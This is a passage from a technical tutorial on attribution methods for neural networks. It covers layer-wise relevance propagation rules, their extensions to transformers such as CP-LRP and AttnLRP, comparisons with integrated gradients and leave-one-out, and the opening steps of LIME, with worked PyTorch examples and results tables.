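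The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. The parameters must satisfy α − β = 1, which conserves relevance if a neuron has contributions of both signs. Bach and colleagues added the two parts and required α + β = 1, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the same setting as α = 2, β = 1 in most later papers. Both conventions are still in use, so it helps to check which one a paper follows before copying its parameters.

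With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. This positive-only rule cannot produce a negative score when the output and the input features are positive. The γ rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule.

The rules give very different results on the small network:

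| Rule | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, −1 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 5, −0.83 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| γ = 0.25 | 5.77, −0.77 | 0.27 | 4.73 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 10, −5 | −3.33 | 18.33 | 15 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 5, 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

The sign of x1's relevance score depends on the rule. Under the γ rule, the score changes from negative to positive at γ = 1/6. A positive score agrees with the effect of removing x1, which lowers the output from 5 to 4. But this agreement doesn't confirm the positive-only rule, because that rule would have given x1 a score of at least zero even if removing it had raised the output.

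The scores sum to 15 because h1 has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive part. Using α = 1 and β = 0 for such neurons restores the sum to 5, with scores of −6.67 and 11.67. Software has to handle this case explicitly.

The pixel rule is for the first layer of an image classifier, where each value lies between a known minimum and maximum, low_i and high_i. The basic rule gives a black pixel a score of zero, as IG does with a black baseline. The pixel rule instead measures how far the pixel is from the value that would activate the neuron least. If the weight is −1 and pixels range from 0 to 1, a black pixel has q = 1, because its darkness helps activate the neuron. For inputs with no fixed range, Montavon and colleagues give a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

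The basic, ε and γ rules fit into one short function:

```python
import torch

W1 = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [3., -1.]])    # weights from x1, x2 to h1, h2
W2 = torch.tensor([[2., -1.]])              # weights from h1, h2 to y

def propagate(a, W, R, gamma=0.0, eps=1e-9):
    W = W + gamma * W.clamp(min=0)
    z = W @ a
    z = z + eps * torch.where(z >= 0, 1.0, -1.0)
    return a * (W.T @ (R / z))

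x = torch.tensor([1., 2.])
h = torch.relu(W1 @ x)
y = W2 @ h

R_h = propagate(h, W2, y)
print(R_h, propagate(x, W1, R_h))           # [6, -1] and [-1, 6]
R_h = propagate(h, W2, y, gamma=0.25)
print(propagate(x, W1, R_h, gamma=0.25))    # [0.2747, 4.7253]
```

The function does a forward step, a division, a backward step and a multiplication. Montavon and colleagues point out that neural network libraries already provide the forward and backward steps, so the same procedure works for convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image.

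### Which rule for which layer

Most users combine several rules in one network. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues recommend the γ rule for the convolutional layers near the input and the basic or ε rule for other layers. Image classifiers usually use the basic rule near the output, the ε rule in the middle, the γ rule in the lower convolutional layers and the pixel rule in the first layer. The lower layers need the most smoothing because their relevances are nearly the final heatmap.

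Montavon and colleagues (2017) recommended a simpler approach, with the positive-only rule in all hidden layers and the pixel rule in the first layer. They switch the hidden layers to α = 2, β = 1 if the heatmap is too diffuse or if evidence against the class matters. That setting worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They note that the ε rule has been used successfully for text classification. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) also concludes that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

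Pooling layers, which summarise a group of neurons in one number, need their own rule. For max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation, Bach and colleagues send all the relevance to the neuron with that activation. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it in proportion to the activations, so that the explanation doesn't change abruptly when a different neuron has the largest activation. Attention layers, which multiply activations by one another, also need special treatment.

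If someone tries many combinations of rules and keeps the most attractive heatmap, that heatmap may not reflect what the network uses. Montavon and colleagues suggest choosing rules by a measurement instead, such as how fast the output falls when removing the highest-scoring pixels.

In return, LRP is fast, because each explanation takes only one forward and one backward pass. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for a version of IG that evaluated the network 25 times per image.

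### Deep Taylor decomposition

Although the rules so far look like practical fixes, several of them can be derived using deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by taking its value at a reference point and adding, for each input, the slope at that point times the input's difference from its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point, the point is called a root, and the added terms divide the function's value among the inputs.

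Applying Taylor decomposition to a whole network requires a root near the input, which is hard to find. Bach and colleagues explain that a search close to an image can end at a picture that looks identical to the original, in which case the difference between the two does not help explain the prediction. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time.

The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, R_k = a_k·c_k. For a ReLU neuron, R_k is then a ReLU function of the neuron's inputs, and its roots are easy to find. For example, h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2) has relevance 1 at (1, 2) with c = 1. Lowering only x1, the input with the positive weight, brings the neuron to zero at (2/3, 2). Multiplying the slopes, 3 and −1, by the inputs' distances from this root, 1/3 and 0, gives x1 a relevance of 1 and x2 a relevance of 0,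 as in the positive-only rule. Shrinking both inputs in proportion leads instead to the root (0, 0), which gives 3 and −2, as in the basic rule.

Samek and colleagues show that the γ rule corresponds to a search direction between these two. The pixel rule comes from a search restricted to permitted pixel values. Each propagation rule therefore implies a reference point for every neuron, much as IG has one baseline for the whole network. By choosing a rule, LRP users also choose what the network's activations are compared with, even though they don't have to name a baseline.

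The argument is exact for one neuron but approximate for a chain of layers. After the first step, the factor c of a neuron in the layer below depends slightly on that neuron's own activation. Montavon and colleagues treat c as constant because the dependence passes through two nested sums. Their derivation of the positive-only rule also requires biases of zero or less. They recommend enforcing this during training, but many existing networks don't meet the condition.

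The positive-only rule does have a practical advantage, because its scores change gradually. Montavon and colleagues demonstrate this with a ReLU network for max(x1, x2), the function on which IG jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1):

```
max(x1, x2) = 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x1 + x2)
```

The formula holds for positive inputs. The positive-only rule gives scores of 0.505 and 0.495 at (1, 0.99), and 0.495 and 0.505 at (0.99, 1).

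### When LRP is gradient × input

The basic rule gave the small network the scores (−1, 6), the same as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues prove a general result that explains this match for the ε rule when ε is negligible and the biases receive their share of the relevance.

The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose the relevance of each neuron in some layer is its activation times a multiplier, R_k = a_k·c_k. This is true at the output, where the multiplier is 1. If f is the nonlinear function, then a_k = f(z_k), and the rule gives the layer below

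```
R_i = Σ_k (a_i·w_ik / z_k) · f(z_k)·c_k = a_i · Σ_k w_ik · [f(z_k)/z_k] · c_k
```

So R_i is again an activation times a multiplier. The chain rule uses the same sum to compute gradients, but with the derivative f′(z_k) in place of the ratio f(z_k)/z_k. The ε rule is therefore an ordinary backward pass with a modified gradient, followed by multiplication with the input. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so in a ReLU network the result equals gradient × input.

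Using the ε rule with a tiny ε in every layer of such a network thus adds nothing to the simpler method and fails in the same cases. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of saturation, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the hidden neuron is off and the ε rule gives x a score of 0, although they credit LRP with avoiding this problem. To get scores that differ from the simpler method's, the user needs a larger ε, another rule or another treatment of the biases.

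For other nonlinear functions, the ratio f(z)/z can differ greatly from the derivative. The hyperbolic tangent causes little trouble because it passes through zero, so the ratio is its average slope between 0 and z. But the sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0. At z = 0.01 its derivative is about 0.25, while the ratio is about 50. At z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50, which reverses the sign of the relevance even though the sigmoid always increases. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, has the same problem because it equals about 0.69 at zero.

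Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to give meaningful attributions with either function on networks that read handwritten digits. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspect these large ratios are the cause. GELU, another smooth relative of the ReLU, avoids large ratios because it is zero at zero and its ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

### Two networks that compute the same function

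Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it violates implementation invariance. As evidence, the appendix of their paper gives this pair of equivalent networks:

```
f(x1, x2) = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
g(x1, x2) = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )
```

The inner parts differ when x1 is below 1, but both outputs are then zero, so f and g always have the same output. At (3, 1) both equal 1. IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because the outer ReLU is active only on the second half of the path.

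The LRP result depends on whether the biases receive a share of the relevance. If they don't, the outer neuron of f divides its relevance of 1 in proportion to the contributions 3 and −1, which gives scores of (1.5, −0.5). In g, the contributions are 2 and −1, so the scores are (2, −1). The two networks get different explanations, which is consistent with the objection.

If the biases do receive a share of the relevance, the outer neuron of f sends 3 to x1, −1 to x2 and −1 to its bias. In g, the outer neuron sends 2 to the neuron ReLU(x1 − 1), which passes 3 to x1 and −1 to its own bias. In both cases, x1 scores 3 and x2 scores −1.

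| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| Basic rule, no share for biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| Basic rule, with a share for biases | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| Positive-only rule | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The scores agree because the basic rule, with a share for the biases, is equivalent to gradient × input in any ReLU network, and gradients depend only on the function. However, the scores here sum to 2, while the output is 1. A user of the basic rule must therefore choose between scores that add up to the output and scores that do not depend on the implementation.

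The positive-only rule passes this test but fails others. For positive inputs, max(x1, x2) also equals ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2). At (1, 0.99), the positive-only rule assigns x1 and x2 scores of 0.01 and 0.99 in this version, compared with 0.505 and 0.495 in the earlier one. Neither network has any biases, so treating biases differently cannot remove the discrepancy.

Defenders of LRP can reply that an explanation may rightly depend on a network's internal structure, which Samek and colleagues say LRP uses explicitly. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different procedures, and an explanation of how one works should not fit the other. Likewise, the two networks for max(x1, x2) reach their answer through different comparisons, and deleting a neuron would affect them differently. Implementation invariance is a reasonable requirement for explaining how the output depends on the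 input, but a less compelling one for explaining how a particular network produced that output.

Sundararajan and colleagues answer that training may settle on either of two equivalent networks by chance, and that such accidents should not affect an explanation. Their pair of networks supports this, since f and g differ only in where they subtract 1, and it is hard to see why that should raise the score of x1 from 1.5 to 2. Dependence on structure can be legitimate, but that does not mean each difference LRP produces reflects something worth knowing about the network.

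### Merging batch normalisation into its neighbours

The same problem arises in ordinary networks that use batch normalisation. During training, this technique rescales each neuron's sum with the mean and spread of a group of examples. After training, the mean m and spread s are fixed, so the layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another. A program can therefore merge it into the layer before it without changing the function:

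```
separate:  z = Σ_i w_i·x_i + b,   then   g·(z − m)/s + t
merged:    Σ_i (g·w_i/s)·x_i + [ g·(b − m)/s + t ]
```

Here g and t are learned constants. If the normalisation comes first, the constants go into the following layer instead. Rewriting a network in a standard form like this before applying LRP is called canonization. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) lists merging batch normalisation among the common assumptions of LRP.

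Skipping this step can assign relevance to the wrong feature. Suppose a neuron computes x1 − x2 at the input (1, 3), giving −2, and the normalisation multiplies this by −1, giving 2. The merged neuron computes x2 − x1, so the positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to x2. If the layers stay separate, the normalisation layer has only one input, so it passes all the relevance back to the sum x1 − x2. The rule then assigns it all to x1, the only positive term in that sum, although x1 lowers the final result. Ignoring the normalisation layer on the backward pass leads to the same mistake.

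In a ReLU network, merging these layers doesn't change the scores from the basic rule with a share for biases, which equal gradient × input either way. For rules that treat positive and negative weights differently, merging affects which weights count as positive. People who publish LRP heatmaps should therefore report whether they merged the layers.

### Relative LRP and averaged maps

Two papers from 2025 address the instability of LRP scores. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove the division by z_k, which they blame for most of the trouble, and leave no parameter to tune. In a fully connected layer, their rule (R-LRP) is

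```
R_(i←k) = a_i·w_ik · R_k / M_k     with M_k = the number of inputs of neuron k
```

The problem they solve comes partly from their version of the basic rule, which leaves the bias out of the denominator. A neuron's bias can then give it a large activation while the denominator is close to zero. In a ReLU network, if the denominator includes the bias, it equals an active neuron's activation, so the two cancel.

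R-LRP conserves relevance only up to a common factor. On the small network it gives scores of 3.75 and 17.5, which sum to 21.25. Rescaled to sum to the output of 5, the scores become 0.88 and 4.12, so x1 is positive again. Without the division, a message grows with the total input of the neuron that sends it, so h1, with a total of 3, has more influence than h2, with a total of 1.

That makes R-LRP sensitive to a rescaling of the weights that should not affect the scores. If we double the weights into h2 and halve the weight out of it, the network computes the same function, and the basic, γ and αβ rules give the same scores. Under R-LRP, the scores change from (3.75, 17.5) to (0, 20). If we instead triple the incoming weights and divide the outgoing one by three, the R-LRP score of x1 becomes negative.

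The method nevertheless did well in Nyiri and Gibaru's tests. On a classifier of cats and dogs, they kept the 15% of input values with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. The classifier was right 81% of the time with R-LRP's selection and 62% with the next best selection. They also tested 2,000 synthetic images from 1,000 classes. On the deep network ResNet50, the repeated divisions of the ε rule made the numbers overflow unless ε was above 1, and values that large gave poor maps. The γ rule also did badly, and R-LRP beat the αβ rule.

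The experiments compared R-LRP only with single rules that had fixed parameters, so they do not show whether R-LRP would beat a mixture of rules chosen layer by layer. R-LRP still divides by sums at a ResNet's skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers.

Averaging is another way to reduce noise. Montavon and colleagues recommend shifting the image by a few pixels, computing a heatmap for each shifted copy, moving the heatmaps back into place and averaging them. Binder and colleagues ask how many copies are needed when the changes are random, such as added noise or altered colours. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, as it does for gradients, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound on the error for gradients also depends on the size of the network's weights, because large weights allow large gradients. The bound for the αβ rule doesn't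 depend on the weights' size, because each neuron passes on fixed proportions of its relevance. Binder and colleagues offer this as the reason LRP maps change little when someone randomises a network's later layers.

For the positive-only rule, with the output's relevance set to 1, each pixel's score lies between 0 and 1. A standard inequality shows that 738 copies bring a pixel's average within 0.05 of its long-run value with 95% probability. This guarantee is weak for photographs, because if 50,176 pixels share a relevance of 1, the average score is about 0.00002, and an error of 0.05 is about 2,500 times larger. With α = 2 and β = 1, the possible range of scores also grows with depth. The bound on that range is about 3.2 billion for 16 layers, and the required number of copies grows with the square of the bound. These figures describe the worst case, and real averages may settle much sooner.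 As with the steps of IG, the practical check is to double the number of copies and see whether the averages change.

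## Applying relevance propagation to transformers

The LRP rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs, which are multiplied by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations by other activations, so LRP needs additional rules for them.

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Its attention layers pass information between tokens. From each token's activations, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers using learned weights: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between token j's query and token i's key determines how much of token i's value enters the output at position j:

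```
score:   Z_ji = q_j · k_i / √d            d = length of a key
weight:  A_ji = exp(Z_ji) / Σ_m exp(Z_jm)     (softmax)
output:  O_j  = Σ_i A_ji · v_i
```

An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of the values, and both the weights A and the values depend on the input. If we apply the basic rule to the values with A held fixed, and then to A with the values held fixed, each application distributes all the output's relevance, so the total doubles.

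The softmax causes a different problem. If all the scores are zero, each of N tokens still gets a weight of 1/N, so part of the output doesn't come from any score.

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient × input gives scores that sum to nearly zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculate in *XAI for Transformers* that the layer preserves ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance, where ε is a small constant in the denominator. With ε = 0.000001 and a variance of 1, this fraction is about one millionth.

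### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum, and all the relevance goes to the values. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. In PyTorch, it requires only a `detach()` call on each of these quantities, followed by gradient × input. It is at least as fast as plain gradient × input, and usually faster, because there are fewer paths to backpropagate through.

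Ali and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, they started with an empty sentence and restored the words in order of relevance. The average probability of the correct class was 0.847 with gradient × input and 0.908 with CP-LRP. Most of the gain came from treating the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which gave 0.907 on its own. Treating only the attention weights as constants gave 0.855.

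*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP code for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. Outside those blocks, the code omitted the rule that passes relevance through activation functions unchanged. Two implementations of CP-LRP may therefore give different scores.

### AttnLRP: dividing relevance between the factors

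CP-LRP gives no relevance to the queries and keys, although they determine which tokens the model attends to. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide relevance equally between multiplied factors instead. For values with a single component, the two methods use these formulas:

```
CP-LRP:   R(v_i)  = Σ_j A_ji·v_i / O_j · R(O_j)
          R(A_ji) = 0

AttnLRP:  R(v_i)  = Σ_j A_ji·v_i / (2·O_j) · R(O_j)
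          R(A_ji) = A_ji·v_i / (2·O_j) · R(O_j)
          R(Z_ji) = Z_ji · [ R(A_ji) − A_ji · Σ_m R(A_jm) ]
```

The last line comes from a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax at the actual scores. AttnLRP then divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key. For layer normalisation, it holds the divisor fixed, as CP-LRP does.

Suppose, for example, that one output attends to two tokens with scores of ln 3 and 0, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. If the tokens' values are 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

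```python
import math, torch

z = torch.tensor([math.log(3), 0.], requires_grad=True)   # scores
v = torch.tensor([4., 8.], requires_grad=True)            # values

out = (torch.softmax(z, 0).detach() * v).sum()            # CP-LRP
out.backward()
print(v.detach() * v.grad)                                # [3, 2]

v.grad = None
out = (torch.softmax(z, 0) * v).sum()                     # AttnLRP
(out / 2).backward()                                      # half to each factor
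print(v.detach() * v.grad)                                # [1.5, 1]
print(z.detach() * z.grad)                                # [-0.41, 0]
```

AttnLRP gives the first score negative relevance because raising it moves weight from the value 8 to the value 4, which lowers the output. CP-LRP misses this effect. However, AttnLRP's relevances sum to only 2.09 because the constant part of the softmax absorbs the rest. The second score is zero, so it receives no relevance, even though raising it would raise the output.

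Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because the alternatives are unstable. Rules that pass all the relevance to the scores can assign some to a score of zero, and the next rule then divides by zero. On LLaMA 2 7B, an open-weight language model, two earlier rules of this kind produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

The code works because AttnLRP, like the basic rule, is a form of gradient × input with a modified backward pass. The program halves the gradient at each product of activations, holds the normalisation divisors fixed and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this shortcut to explain forecasts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP over the graph of operations that the automatic differentiation library builds,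 so it does not need separate code for each architecture.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several language models. For IMDB movie reviews and Wikipedia text, the table shows how much the model's output differs between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. For SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it shows how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

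| Method | LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information flows between tokens. The version in the table also scales the attention weights by their gradients.

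AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP comes only partly from how it handles attention. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral also multiply activations in their feed-forward layers, and Mixtral uses a softmax to route each token to specialised subnetworks. On Mixtral, using the AttnLRP rules only for attention raised CP-LRP's accuracy from 50% to 70%. Extending them to the feed-forward products raised it to 78%, and extending them to the routing raised it to 96%. The two methods perform almost equally well on Flan-T5, which has neither of these features.

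The IG results are a weak test of the method, because 20 steps is the low end of the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

For image transformers, the rule for the ordinary layers matters more than the treatment of attention. On ViT-B-16, replacing the ε rule with the γ rule in most of these layers raised CP-LRP's score on the removal test from 2.53 to 6.06, close to the 6.19 that AttnLRP reached with the γ rule. Achtibat and colleagues saw little noise in the language models' attributions, so they kept the ε rule for those models.

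### Cost, memory and use on language models

A 20-step IG explanation requires about 20 times as much computation as an LRP explanation. It doesn't need 20 times the memory, because a program can run the steps one after another.

Memory can still be a problem for both methods, since the backward pass needs activations from the forward pass. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others, which requires a second forward pass. Even so, LRP on LLaMA 2 70B with 4,096 tokens needed more memory than was available on a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors. Methods that only remove tokens and rerun the model did fit, but they need about one forward pass per token. Achtibat and colleagues also had to turn off FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, because their LRP code needs the attention weights. IG needs only ordinary gradients,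 so it can use FlashAttention.

LRP also gives a relevance score to every neuron between the input and the output. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons usually responded to text about cold places. When the researchers switched it off and strongly activated another neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons can affect the output, but because both were changed at once, it does not show how much the "cold" neuron contributed to the original answer.

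Achtibat and colleagues provide their method as a Python library, LXT, with examples for LLaMA and other models. LRP needs a model's weights and activations, so users cannot apply it to models they can reach only through a company's interface.

### Attributing relevance to position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Others, including LLaMA, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman et al., 2025) argues that earlier LRP methods lose part of the relevance because they assign none to position.

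Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position. If the model adds an embedding E and a position vector P, the ε rule divides the relevance in proportion to the two. For rotations, AttnLRP first computes the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, and half of each goes to the rotation:

```
added position:    R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)
rotated position:  R(rotation) = ½·R(rotated query) + ½·R(rotated key)
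```

A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its position in every layer. Bakish and colleagues prove that their propagation rules conserve relevance, but this sum leaves out negative relevance. The final scores therefore can't show evidence against a prediction, and they may not sum to the output.

They tested the method on LLaMA models by restoring tokens in order of relevance. The first measure below is the area under the resulting curve, and the second is the squared error relative to the model's original output.

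| Model and task | Method | Area (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 |
| | Position only | 0.771 | 6.79 |
| | PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.07 |
| | Position only | 0.788 | 3.92 |
| | PA-LRP | 0.806 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.4 |
| | Position only | 0.374 | 61.0 |
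| | PA-LRP | 0.377 | 61.3 |

Positional relevance carries useful information, since it does about as well alone as AttnLRP does. Bakish and colleagues report a 51% reduction in error on Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the position-only scores, and the reduction for the combined method is 39%. For LLaMA 3 predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles, the area rose only from 0.559 to 0.562.

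The gains also depend on how the scores are added up. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for LLaMA 2. On image transformers, it did better when the least relevant pixels were removed first, but did worse in half of the comparisons when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

### Products and implementation invariance

AttnLRP's equal division makes its scores depend on the order of multiplication. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with y = x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

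```
(x1·x2)·x3:   12 to x1·x2, 12 to x3;   then 6 to x1, 6 to x2     →  (6, 6, 12)
x1·(x2·x3):   12 to x1, 12 to x2·x3;   then 6 to x2, 6 to x3     →  (12, 6, 6)
```

The function is the same both times, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Treating the expression as one three-way product would give each factor 8, since AttnLRP divides relevance equally among any number of factors. IG with a baseline of zero also gives each factor 8. Leave-one-out, which measures the change in the output when one feature is removed, gives each factor 24, because setting any factor to zero makes the output zero. CP-LRP does no better, because it would give all 24 to whichever factor it treated as the value.

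You et al. then trained a small attention network without a softmax to read handwritten digits. Without the softmax, multiplying the queries and keys first gives the same output as multiplying the keys and values first. The AttnLRP scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while the IG scores were identical. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore shows that the flaw can affect a trained network, but not how much it matters in a standard transformer.

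### When two yardsticks disagree

You and colleagues also asked which method best approximates leave-one-out. They used versions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews from SST and IMDB. They used the attention mask to hide each token in turn from the rest of the model and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They then correlated these changes with each method's scores and averaged the correlations over the reviews. They also ran a removal test like that of Achtibat and colleagues.

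| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal gap. On IMDB, CP-LRP is better on both measures, though only barely on correlation. In the LLaMA 2 tests, by contrast, AttnLRP had the larger gap on IMDB as well.

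You and colleagues blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's weaker correlation. The rule approximates the softmax by its slope at the current scores, but removing a token is a large change. To find out where this matters, they switched the rule off in some layers and sent all the relevance to the values there. On SST, doing this in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above CP-LRP's 0.52. They conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results don't fully support this, because switching the rule off in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

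The same experiment suggests that AttnLRP's small lead in the SST removal gap means little. Using the softmax rule only in the first layer gave a gap of 0.98, compared with 0.79 when no layer used it. This difference of 0.19 is much larger than the 0.04 between the two methods.

The disagreement is not surprising, because the two tests measure different things. Leave-one-out removes one token and keeps all the others, so it can miss redundant evidence. For example, if y = min(1, x1 + x2) and both features equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen in a review with several words of praise. This may explain why leave-one-out has a smaller removal gap than either LRP method, especially on the longer IMDB reviews. An attribution can therefore be right despite a low correlation with leave-one-out, and even when its removal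 gap is large, its scores may not equal the effects of removing individual tokens.

Leave-one-out scores also depend on how the token is removed. In the two-token example above, hiding the first token puts all the attention weight on the second and raises the output from 5 to 8, so the first token's score is −3. Setting its value to zero but keeping the attention weights lowers the output to 2, which gives a score of 3, the same as CP-LRP. You et al. acknowledge that masking may create inputs unlike the training data. They also rescale each set of scores to sum to 1, which reverses the signs if the original sum is negative. This could distort some correlations, including those for IG.

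The simplest way to find the effect of removing one word from a short text is to measure it directly. Doing this for every token in a 20-token sentence takes 21 forward passes. An LRP method is more useful for long texts or for ranking tokens whose evidence overlaps. In those cases, the removal test is the more relevant check.

### Choosing rules by masking genes

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used such a test to choose rules for transformers that read the gene activity of single cells. Their Cell2Sentence models are language models that receive a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. scGPT receives each gene's name together with its activity level. A simple classifier on top of each model predicts the cell type. The researchers masked genes in order of relevance and measured the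 same kind of gap as in the earlier removal tests:

| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| IG | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Gradient × input | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

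They chose the AttnLRP rule for Pythia and scGPT. For Gemma2, they treated attention weights as fixed but still divided relevance equally at the products in the feed-forward layers, so the choice can vary within a network.

Both versions of LRP beat the other methods on all three models, but the comparison favours LRP somewhat because the researchers tried two attention rules for LRP and reported only one version of IG, without its baseline or number of steps. IG nearly matched LRP on Pythia but did worse than random scores on scGPT, so its settings may matter a lot.

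The choice between the two LRP rules can also matter very little. In a model that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the AttnLRP rule with fixed attention weights in one part of the network. The new gene rankings had a correlation with the old ones of 0.999 when the relevance came from one cell and 0.946 when it came from all the cells processed together. When they removed the input that identifies the altered gene, the resulting changes in the output had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the relevance that LRP had given to that input.

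## Fitting LIME and surrogate trees to the same model

IG needs a network's gradients, and LRP needs its weights and activations. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can use neither method, but can still fit a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the network's predictions. Skater offers both LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a surrogate around one input, and surrogate trees, which approximate the network over a whole dataset.

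### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier. It has five steps:

1. Choose interpretable features, which are pieces of the input that a person can recognise. These are words for text, patches of similar pixels (superpixels) for images, and ranges of values (bins) for the columns of a table.
2. Make perturbed copies of the input by changing a random selection of these features. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list the usual changes: delete a word or put a placeholder in its place, paint a superpixel in a neutral colour, or draw a new value for a column.
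3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

The last two steps solve this problem:

```
explanation = the g that minimises  L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

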